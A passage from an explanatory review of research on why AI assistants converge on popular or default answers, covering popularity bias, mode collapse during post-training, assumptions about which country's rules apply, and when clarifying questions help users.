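PopDebias raised average accuracy in the trap from 43.8% to 75.8%, but a large gain is easy there because always picking the least popular option would score 100% without reading the question. The gain at baseline, from 42.5% to 49.6%, is more informative, although favoring obscure answers could help there too, since they are often right in PopMCQ even when the wrong options are random. In the reverse setting, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points.

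Preferring popular answers may help on ordinary exams. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, studied three sets of science questions and estimated how much text in Wikipedia and other collections related to each option. Right answers were more prevalent than wrong ones, and always picking the most prevalent option scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. A model that always discounted popular answers could therefore do worse on such exams. Discounting is also hard to apply to an assistant, because most users do not supply a list of possible answers.

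Warning the models did not help much. Abdallah and colleagues told four models to choose by factual accuracy, not by how common the options were. On questions that set a popular wrong answer against a little-known right one, accuracy changed by between −4.2 and +2.8 points.

### Why consistent errors survive training

PopMCQ tests finished models, so it can't show how they came to prefer a wrong answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems. In the main experiment, each of 5,000 problems appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In the training data for some models, the errors followed no pattern, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. For other models, the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding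 a(b + c) as ab + c.

When errors are scattered, a model is more likely to give the right answer than any one error, partly because each error appears in fewer texts. Suppose half of the texts give the right solution and the other half are divided equally among ten different errors. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 50% and each error 5%, so the right solution would be ten times as likely as any single error even though the model had no preference for truth. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from the first version of the study because they depended on comparisons that this effect distorts.

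The revised study compares the right solution with all the possible errors combined. A model with 86 million parameters gave the right solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were scattered, where copying the frequencies would give 50%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, it gave the right solution 48.8%, or 49.3% when both solutions were equally long. The model thus showed a modest preference for truth over scattered errors, but none over a consistent falsehood. When models wrote answers, those trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with false rules.

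Krestnikov's original explanation was that a model can store a consistent rule more compactly than a long list of unrelated errors. Two experiments designed to test this did not support it. The results seemed to depend on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. Models with 474 million parameters assigned the right solution about 55% of the probability when the errors were unpredictable, but 43% when one visible digit determined which error appeared. The lower figure could also mean that those models were worse at arithmetic. In one exception, a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution, and the right solution still received 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

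When a consistent falsehood appears more often than the truth in training data, models give it a higher probability. Krestnikov varied the proportion of false and correct solutions used to train models with 3.5 million parameters, and measured how often they gave the false solution a higher average probability per token than the correct one.

| Share of texts with the false rule | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
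|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

Vote splitting cannot explain these results, because each problem had only one false solution. The results fit the earlier experiment with fictional people, in which greater exposure strengthened a model's preference.

A right answer in the minority can still be the most probable one if the wrong answers differ from each other. When Krestnikov included four solutions with varied errors for every correct one, the correct solution made up 20% of the texts, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it a probability of 36%, or 31% when the solutions were equally long.

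These are small models trained on narrow text, so the percentages do not carry over to commercial assistants. But the distinction probably matters for advice, because a myth that many websites repeat in the same form should be harder for training to filter out than the same number of unrelated mistakes. (Repetition among documents that an assistant retrieves is a separate question.) Advice that suits most people but not the user is also consistent, like the old command in the earlier library example. Unlike Krestnikov's false rules, it often appears with a clue to when it applies, such as a version number.

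### Tests of common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses common misconceptions to test language models. Its 817 questions are designed to draw out false answers that models learn by imitating people. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. This may be because larger models learn their training text better, including its falsehoods. Lin and colleagues also considered whether the questions happened to exploit other weaknesses of large models.

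Recent models come close to the human score on a multiple-choice version of the test, but many of the answers can be guessed from the wording of the options. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version and reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) that models scored about the same on both, which suggests the models had not been exploiting the flaw much.

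The two-choice version has a similar problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length and the number of negations. It separated right answers from wrong ones with 68.9% accuracy, again without seeing the questions. Negations were the most useful clue, presumably because the right response to a myth is often to deny it. They then removed the pairs whose wording most clearly revealed the right answer, which left 476 of 790. A high multiple-choice score on the unfiltered versions is therefore weak evidence that a model resists misconceptions. The 2021 result does not have this problem, because the models wrote their own answers.

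In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle misconceptions at different points in pretraining, using saved copies of two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Apertus. Each prompt began with example claims that either sounded true and were true, such as "Crocodiles are reptiles", or sounded false and were false. The model then had to judge one of 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", or one of 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned from the examples to judge whether a claim sounds true, rather than whether it is true, would get these wrong.

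During training, the models switched repeatedly between judging what was true and judging what sounded true, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. In a related test, the model was given example sums whose answers happened to go up by one each time, and it had to solve the next sum instead of continuing the pattern. OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 81% to 0% and returned to 82% within about 40 billion tokens of training, out of more than 2 trillion up to that point.

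Wen and colleagues suggest that simple patterns and more general methods compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which the model uses. Larger models used the general methods more often but still switched between the two on harder tasks. Because the training text was in random order, how often a misconception appeared overall should have changed little between one saved copy of a model and the next. Frequency alone therefore can't explain why one copy accepted a misconception that the next rejected.

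## How post-training narrows answers to one default

AI assistants' answers can be much more uniform than people's. When Parikh's One-Word Census asked 105 models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In a study of American students, only 31% gave oak as their first answer, so a model that matched their proportions would say "oak" about a third of the time. Post-training is a likely cause of the difference, because each of its stages can make the most likely answer even more likely.

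### How each stage can narrow the answers

The web may contain thousands of people's answers to a question, while the supervised fine-tuning examples contain only a few, perhaps from a small team or another model. The assistant may then give those few answers more consistently than people do. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models could be less varied or more varied than their target answers, depending on the model and the dataset.

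The reward stage often relies on people who compare pairs of answers. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues argue that these raters tend to choose the more familiar text even when both answers are equally correct, which they call typicality bias. In simplified form, they write the reward for answer a to question q as:

r(q,a) = u(q,a) + α log P(a|q)

Here u(q,a) is the answer's true quality, P(a|q) is its probability under the model before the reward stage, and α is the strength of raters' bias toward more probable answers. If α is zero, raters reward only quality.

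If β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model, the best possible result of training is:

P_new(a|q) ∝ P(a|q)^(1 + α/β) × e^(u(q,a)/β)

If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, they stay there without the bias. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the leading answer rises to 69%. If α is four times β, the leading answer rises to 88%. Among equally good answers, the bias therefore works like a lower sampling temperature, except that training has built it into the model.

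A better answer can still become more likely than a more familiar one, but the bias makes this harder. Its lead in quality must exceed (α + β) times the logarithm of the ratio of the familiar answer's starting probability to its own. When α equals β, the required lead is twice what it would be without the bias.

The question q includes whatever the user has stated, so the formula does not imply that a model will ignore the user's conditions. In the earlier library example, suppose a user mentions the new version and the starting model gives the new command a probability of 70%. If raters can't tell which command works, a bias with α equal to β raises this to 84%. But if the starting model gives the new command only 40%, the same bias lowers it to 31%. Raters who test the commands would reward the right one, so typicality bias should do the most harm when raters can't check whether an answer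 fits the case.

Optimization can concentrate probability even without this bias. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher, a β of 0.05 gives the higher-reward answer 88% of the probability. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training objectives of this kind often concentrate probability on a narrow set of preferred responses.

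Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a way to recover some variety, called Verbalized Sampling. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as, or worse than, simply asking for many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. A list may help a user who can recognize the option that fits, but picking from it at random ignores the user's conditions.

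### The One-Word Census

Parikh tested 105 models to see how often they choose the same answer when many would be equally good. The models came from more than 20 labs and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Nearly all answered each of the 96 prompts eight times. Every prompt, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", began a new conversation with no standing instructions, at a requested temperature of 1. The models gave 78,348 valid answers in total. Each answer was a single word, so Parikh could compare answers by exact match without needing another model to judge their similarity.

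The census scores each answer by its surprisal, which measures how unusual it is among the other models' answers:

s(a) = −log₂[(n + 1) / (N + V)]

n is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers, including those of the model being scored. Adding 1 keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Suppose 790 of the other models' 830 answers were "oak", and there were 10 different answers. "Oak" then scores 0.09 bits, while an eleventh tree that no other model named would score 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers. Each extra bit means that its answers are typically half as likely among those of other models.

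Scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. The 53 models from leading American labs averaged 1.54. Six models that developers or online communities had tuned, often to take on a persona, averaged 2.50. In 28 of the 96 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers, and in the median category the most common word made up 58%. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

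Word frequency explains little of this. Parikh listed every answer that any model gave in a category and looked up how common each word is in several large text collections. The models' most common answer was the most frequent word on the list in only 14 of 96 categories. Picking from the same lists in proportion to word frequency would produce that answer 12% of the time on average, but the models gave it 63% of the time. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

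Within a category, more frequent words still tended to be given as answers more often, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But frequency seldom determined which word was the top answer, and the top answer's share was unrelated to how common the word was. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that an assistant repeats whichever word it has seen most. It is weaker evidence against the influence of training text in general, because word counts are only a rough guide to the examples that writers give.

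For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers that American undergraduates gave in a study from around 2004. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students'. Parikh also gave each model one vote in each of the 14 categories with complete data, so that a model's repeated answers would not count several times. The models' votes were then about as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the students. Of the models' votes, 92% went to answers that at least one student had also given, but the two groups had the same most common answer in only 5 of the 14 categories. The comparison is only approximate because the students were a narrow group and had to list as many examples as they could.

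The models mostly gave another shared answer when asked for something less obvious. When 44 of them had to name an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian. Of 25 models that can answer with or without reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it, and their average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without.

The one-word format didn't create these defaults. Without it, "oak" still led in 95% of replies, although the favourite painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh. The census is limited as evidence about advice because any tree was a correct answer and no prompt included a condition. A model that always says "oak" might still recommend a smaller tree to someone with a small garden. Unlike a one-word answer, advice can also offer alternatives or begin with a question.

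### Longer answers and everyday advice

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied longer, open-ended answers in *Artificial Hivemind*. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor involving time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters: time as a river and time as a weaver. To compare answers, they converted each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of lists, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8.

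Answers to different prompts typically have a similarity score of only about 0.11, which makes the convergence look strong. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. The paper therefore examines pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how the ideas were separated, 20% to 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than the comparison with different prompts suggested.

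Neither group compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may simply reflect human writing.

Schaeffer and colleagues' data are nevertheless better evidence of a shared default than the similarity scores. They had a language model label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The claim that the answers formed two clusters was therefore wrong, but mainly because one idea dominated. Time was an extreme case, among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested on newer models. Asking for originality lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number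 of different ideas.

Models also seem to offer a narrower range of information than a search engine. Parikh cites a study by Wright and colleagues, *Epistemic diversity and knowledge collapse in large language models* (2025), which compared 27 models with a web search and found less variety in the models' output. Someone who asks an assistant instead of searching may therefore see fewer alternatives. This does not mean the assistant is less accurate, because some of the variety in search results is error.

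In a test closer to ordinary advice, Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies and collected 127,918 answers. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that 90% of the answers about what to study recommended computer science. Of the answers that named a place to put $10,000, 98% recommended an index fund. When told to avoid the obvious answer, the models gave the same second choice, much as in the census. An independent recount of Collier's data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

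Agreement on an index fund may be reasonable. The questions gave no personal details, and an index fund may well be the best single answer for an investor the model knows nothing about. Agreement on computer science is harder to defend, because the best subject depends so much on the student. Neely reports that specific details about the user's situation changed the answers, but so did giving the model a random number to choose with. A change alone therefore doesn't show that the new advice suited the user.

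### Where in training the narrowing happens

Some developers release a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can look for the stage that narrows the answers. Parikh ran the census prompts on three such series, 20 times per stage. The table shows how often each copy gave the answer most common among the 105 models. The preference stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers ranked by preference.

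| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

In all three series, the largest change came with supervised fine-tuning. Part of this change is that the model learned to answer questions, since a pretrained model may continue the text in some other way. To allow for this, Parikh compared the probabilities that the models gave to about six leading answers in each category. The pretrained models already ranked the shared favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's share of those answers' total probability from 44% to 58%.

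Pretraining had therefore often determined the top answer, and in this model fine-tuning increased that answer's lead. Although word frequency rarely identifies the top answer, a model trained only to predict text often does, presumably because it has learned which examples people give in which contexts.

"Serendipity" is an exception. The pretrained OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts, but after fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14%. The word occurs in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of those, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". These few synthetic examples may have created the default, although Parikh did not test this by removing them. Preference training then reduced the word's share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%.

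Other researchers attribute more of the narrowing to preference training. Parikh cites a 2026 study by Liu that traces the loss of variety within a single model's answers to that stage. The researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things, as a study of short stories illustrates. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and measured how well other models could predict their stories.

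After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token to a pretrained model from the other family. After preference training, they were 7.0% less surprising than at the start, so by this measure all the narrowing happened during fine-tuning. A second measure was how much more predictable the stories were to OLMo-2's own final model than to its pretrained version. About 45% of the change in this measure up to the end of preference training came during preference training. Zephyr showed a similar pattern. Fine-tuning may therefore account for most of what makes the writing predictable to any model, while preference training adds habits specific to one family.

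Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether the models came to prefer predictable stories when acting as judges. Developers often use models to score answers, and a judge with that preference could reinforce the narrowing. When the judges chose the better of two stories, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than its pretrained version's. With only ten writing prompts, the researchers could not exclude an increase of about five points for the most unequal pairs. The result is mildly reassuring about small AI judges, but the experiment did not test human raters for typicality bias.

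Later training can also restore variety. Two DeepSeek models in the census, V3-0324 and V3.2, descend from the same pretrained model, but V3-0324 scored only 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23. Developers' choices after pretraining therefore have a large effect on how strongly a model favours its default.

### Puzzles with several right answers

A default can also come from the way a model solves a problem. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) tested this with puzzles that have two to six correct solutions. In the main puzzles, a model must match five items to five values while avoiding a list of forbidden combinations. Hou and Tang told the models that any valid solution was acceptable and ran each puzzle 32 times. On puzzles with six solutions, three open models each gave their most common solution in 58% to 72% of valid answers, compared with about 26% for random choice. Across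 all the puzzles, pairs of these models had the same most common solution 63% to 81% of the time, compared with about 30% by chance.

The puzzles used arbitrary labels, so the popularity of an answer is an unlikely explanation. Hou and Tang instead suspected that the models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first solution they find. A smaller puzzle shows how this could work. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cal can't work Wednesday. There are four valid schedules, and the order of the search determines which one comes first:

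| Search order | First schedule found |
|---|---|
| By name | Ann Monday, Ben Wednesday, Cal Tuesday |
| Fewest options first | Cal Monday, Ann Tuesday, Ben Wednesday |

When the search goes in name order, Ann takes Monday and Ben tries Tuesday, but this leaves no day for Cal, so Ben moves to Wednesday. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest options places Cal first.

Hou and Tang wrote down both methods' predictions for new puzzles before they ran the models. Where the predictions differed, 42% to 48% of answers matched the fewest-options search and 11% to 16% matched the search by name. The fewest-options rule predicts the default fairly well, although more than half of the answers did not match it. The rule describes only the answers, which the models may compute in some other way.

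In a stronger test, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the values raised the share of answers that gave the newly predicted solution by 42 to 49 percentage points, even though the same solutions remained correct. Telling a model to choose a valid solution at random hardly increased variety, but shuffling the puzzle before each request did. On puzzles with six solutions, shuffling raised the variety of Qwen3-1.7B's valid answers from the equivalent of about 2.5 equally common solutions to 4.6. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get more variety by reordering the options than by asking for a random choice.

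Training stages mattered less in Hou and Tang's tests. After supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gave its most common solution in 64% of its valid answers. The figure was 6 percentage points higher after preference training, but the standing instructions had also changed, so the training may not be the cause. Reinforcement learning made no clear difference. Hou and Tang did not test a pretrained model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning created the default.

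The models could still produce the solutions they rarely chose. On six-solution puzzles, the solutions that came last in a search by name each made up 4% to 10% of answers. When the researchers added facts that ruled out every other solution, the models gave the remaining one at least 95% of the time on average. On logic puzzles in ordinary language, the success rate ranged from 77% to 100%, and the models did about as well whether or not the remaining solution was their default.

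The added facts acted much like a user's conditions, and they usually overrode the default answer. However, they also made the puzzles easier, and the prompt contained every rule needed to apply them. A person who tells an assistant that they live at 3,000 metres hasn't explained how altitude affects boiling water, so the model must supply that rule and apply it.

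## When the user leaves out the conditions

A model can't adapt its answer to a fact it doesn't have, and users often leave out the fact that matters most. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and judged that more than half lacked critical information.

Suppose someone asks how to file a tax return without naming a country. The assistant might silently assume American rules, state that assumption ("if you file in the United States"), cover several countries, or ask where the user lives. Covering every case works well when there are two, as with the boiling times for water, but not with nearly 200 tax systems.

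### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the default answer is right with probability p, a wrong answer costs the user L, and a question costs the user k in time and effort. Answering immediately has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Asking costs k, provided that the user's reply leads to the right answer. The assistant should therefore ask when:

(1 − p)L > k

In the earlier library example, the old command is right for 80% of users. If a wrong command wastes two minutes and a question takes half a minute, answering immediately wastes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes on average. That is slightly less time than the question takes, so the assistant should give the old command. For a tax deadline, suppose the default is right for 95% of users but missing the deadline is as bad as losing ten hours. Answering immediately is then as bad as losing 0.05 × 600 = 30 minutes on average, 60 times as long as the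 question takes. Asking would be worthwhile even if the default were right for 99.9% of users.

The rule assumes that asking always fixes the answer, but the user may not know the fact, or the model may ask about the wrong thing. If the answer is right with probability s after the user replies, the condition becomes (s − p)L > k. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version, in which a question is worth the expected improvement in the best available answer. A question therefore has no value if every possible reply would lead to the same answer.

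An assistant can often save users time by stating its assumption instead of asking a question. A question delays every user, whereas a stated assumption takes extra time only when it is wrong and the user has to correct it. But this works only if the user notices the mismatch before acting on the answer. Most people would notice that an answer is about the wrong country, but they may not recognize that a less familiar condition doesn't fit their case.

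People follow the ask-or-answer rule only roughly. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 118 people rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to ask before carrying out an unclear request, such as fetching a pot from one of several cabinets. Ratings were about 20 points higher with two possibilities than with one, but a third made no clear difference. Ratings rose only about 4 points when a mistake would have worse consequences. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) also found that people don't commonly ask about ambiguous language, and that the ambiguity often seems to be a deliberate way to save effort. A good assistant would therefore respond to many ambiguous requests without asking for clarification.

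### Which country's rules a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested what models do when the answer to a question depends on the country but the user doesn't name one. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures", in English and Chinese. They gave each prompt to four American and three Chinese models under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator labelled the 2,520 responses by the country whose rules they used. The table pools results from all seven models for two of the conditions.

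| Rules used in the answer | English, no added instruction | English, one answer required | Chinese, no added instruction | Chinese, one answer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| China | 3.6% | 0.7% | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Another single country or region | 1.2% | 16.0% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Several countries | 46.2% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| General principles only | 25.5% | 8.3% | 35.5% | 42.9% |

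All seven models used Chinese rules more often when prompted in Chinese and American rules more often when prompted in English, under all three conditions. With no added instruction, the American models used Chinese rules in 42.9% of their Chinese-language answers and American rules in 0.8%, so they were not simply favouring their developers' country.

The 74.5% figure describes what models choose when they must give a single answer. Without that requirement, nearly three quarters of the answers in English compared countries or stayed general, which is much safer for a user whose country is unknown. About half of the answers in Chinese used Chinese rules even without the requirement, and adding it hardly changed that share.

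Language is a reasonable clue to a user's country, but some languages are better clues than others. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so China was a fairly good guess. English is a much weaker clue, because an assistant that assumes American rules will be wrong for users in India, Britain and Nigeria. Even a good guess will repeatedly be wrong for the same people, such as a Chinese speaker who works in Germany and asks about unemployment insurance.

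Wang and Suresh do not claim that language alone caused the differences. Translation may have slightly changed the meaning of a prompt, and providers may add hidden instructions based on the user's language or location. The prompts were short phrases without context, unlike most real requests. The study covered only two languages and seven models, and it did not measure whether users noticed or acted on the wrong rules. A second annotator labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83% of them.

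The labels also don't show whether an answer named the country whose rules it used, and they have no category for asking the user. An answer that began "In the United States" would get the same label as one that left the reader to guess. The audit is therefore good evidence of which country models assume, but not of how often they assume it without telling the user.

### Unflagged American assumptions in real questions

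In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) looked for unstated assumptions in the answers of three models, with and without web search. They used 3,077 English questions that people had put to AI assistants. An answer failed if the question gave no clue to the country and the answer relied on American laws, institutions or dollar amounts without saying so. For example, one user asked whether government agencies hire trainees to appraise property. The model listed American agencies and recommended USAJOBS.gov, the US government's recruitment site.

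About 9% of answers failed without search and 13% with it. Search raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's failure rate from about 10% to 21% and GPT-5.4's from about 4% to 9%, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from about 14% to 9%.

These rates are much lower than the share of American answers in the jurisdiction audit, but the two are not comparable because every prompt in the audit depended on the country, while many WildSEEK questions, such as one about foods high in protein, did not. The failure rate among questions that do depend on the country is probably well above 9%. But some of the users were presumably American, so an American answer would have suited them.

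The measurements are also rough. Two people labelled a sample of answers, and their agreement on this criterion, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their differences. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged the full set and matched the human labels on 83% of 31 test answers. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, although the increase for Claude is harder to dismiss.

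### How often models ask

Models rarely ask for a missing fact unless something in the prompt encourages them to. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. More than half of the questions were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the same questions, no model asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases.

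The gap is real but probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Many of the models labelled even clear questions as ambiguous, so some of their correct judgments may reflect a tendency to call everything ambiguous. The prompt also included an instruction to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested newer models on requests closer to everyday use. They took complete queries from real users and removed information in two steps. For example, they started with "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". They first removed the word "summarize", which made the task unclear, and then the details, which left only "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often three leading models responded with a question.

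| Model | Task unclear | Task and details unclear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |

The four open models in the test asked questions even less often. The test classified every first reply as either a question or an answer, so it doesn't show how many answers stated an assumption or covered several cases.

Models can ask more questions when prompted, but they don't get much better at recognizing when a question is needed. With an instruction that encouraged questions, the open model Qwen3.5-27B asked them for between 38% and 47% of the vague queries, up from about 2%. It also asked them for about 43% of the complete queries.

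Whether reasoning helps is unclear. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that nearly all models asked fewer questions than its programming tasks required, and that reasoning improved their code without making them ask more. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, however, reasoning models asked for clarification more often than other models. Reasoning may only make a model better at working out the most likely meaning, which doesn't help a user who means something unusual.

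### Whether asking improves the answer

A clarifying question helps only if it gets the fact that decides the answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the accompanying table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. One model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total of 131,028. Another model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and correctly answered 73,260. The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that a programmer's assistant could ask about the internal state of a cache manager, which might be useful to know, but most users couldn't answer.

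Zhang, Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to ask better questions. Another model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user replied to them. Training favoured the questions that drew out more missing facts and led to better final answers. Afterwards, the model asked clarifying questions in response to 88% to 91% of the vague queries but only 5% of the complete ones.

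Its answers also improved, but asking was only part of the reason. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered all the user's needs.

| Query | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Task unclear | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| Task and details unclear | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The score rose by 0.16 on complete queries, where the model rarely asked questions, so the training must also have improved the answers in some other way. That improvement could account for the whole gain on queries where only the task was unclear. The larger gain on queries that lacked details is better evidence that asking helped, though it may be larger than it would be with real users, because the simulated users always cooperated.

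The best evidence from real users concerns image generation. Pranav M R and colleagues removed details from full descriptions of images and rewarded a small model for recovering them through questions. They then ran a preregistered study, with plans recorded in advance, in which 76 people tried to reproduce reference images with the model's help. People got closer matches with the trained model than with the original, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. Better questions can therefore improve the result and save users time, although people can judge an image at a glance and can't judge tax advice that way.

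### The case against asking more

Asking too many clarifying questions can make results worse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a moderate number of questions raised success on airline and retail tasks from about 15% to over 21%, but excessive questions distracted the model.

Some benchmarks now account for the drawbacks of asking questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave a model one point for identifying what a simulated user meant, then deducted points for the amount of text it wrote and for useless questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 84% of the time with an average of 1.4 questions and scored 0.66. K2-Think V2 succeeded 74% of the time with 4.1 questions and scored −4.24. Most of K2-Think's penalty was for long-windedness, since its deduction for text was 33 times Gemini's but it asked only three times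 as many questions. When users gave vague replies, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked nearly twice as many questions and still succeeded slightly less often.

Reducing unnecessary questions can mean missing a necessary one. *CLARA* (2026) describes a system for queries about cancer genetics that asked every necessary question but also interrupted 13 queries that needed none. An alternative system interrupted far fewer but failed to ask one question that would have changed the result. The first system is better only if that one mistake would do more harm than all the extra interruptions, which is plausible in cancer research but much less so in casual use. Questions can also intrude on privacy, since users may not want to share details such as their health or income.

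Questions may also make people less careful. In an experiment with 180 people (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Is That Clear?*), half got an immediate answer to everyday problems such as choosing a smart lock, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated at the start. For example, one answer suggested a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the user needed it installed within one week.

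| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Those who answered questions were also more satisfied. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the answers they received matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's followed randomly chosen preferences. Overall, those who answered questions were not significantly less likely to report the errors.

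Results from the group that answered questions suggest that the questions did affect people's attention. When the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, people accepted 60% of the faulty answers and pointed out the error in 23%, compared with 43% and 37% when it concerned another topic. Someone who has just told the assistant how they want a lock installed may assume that it has also remembered the deadline. If an assistant asks a good question and then ignores a condition the user had already stated, the user may be less likely to catch the mistake than if it had asked nothing.

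## How to test whether a condition changes the answer

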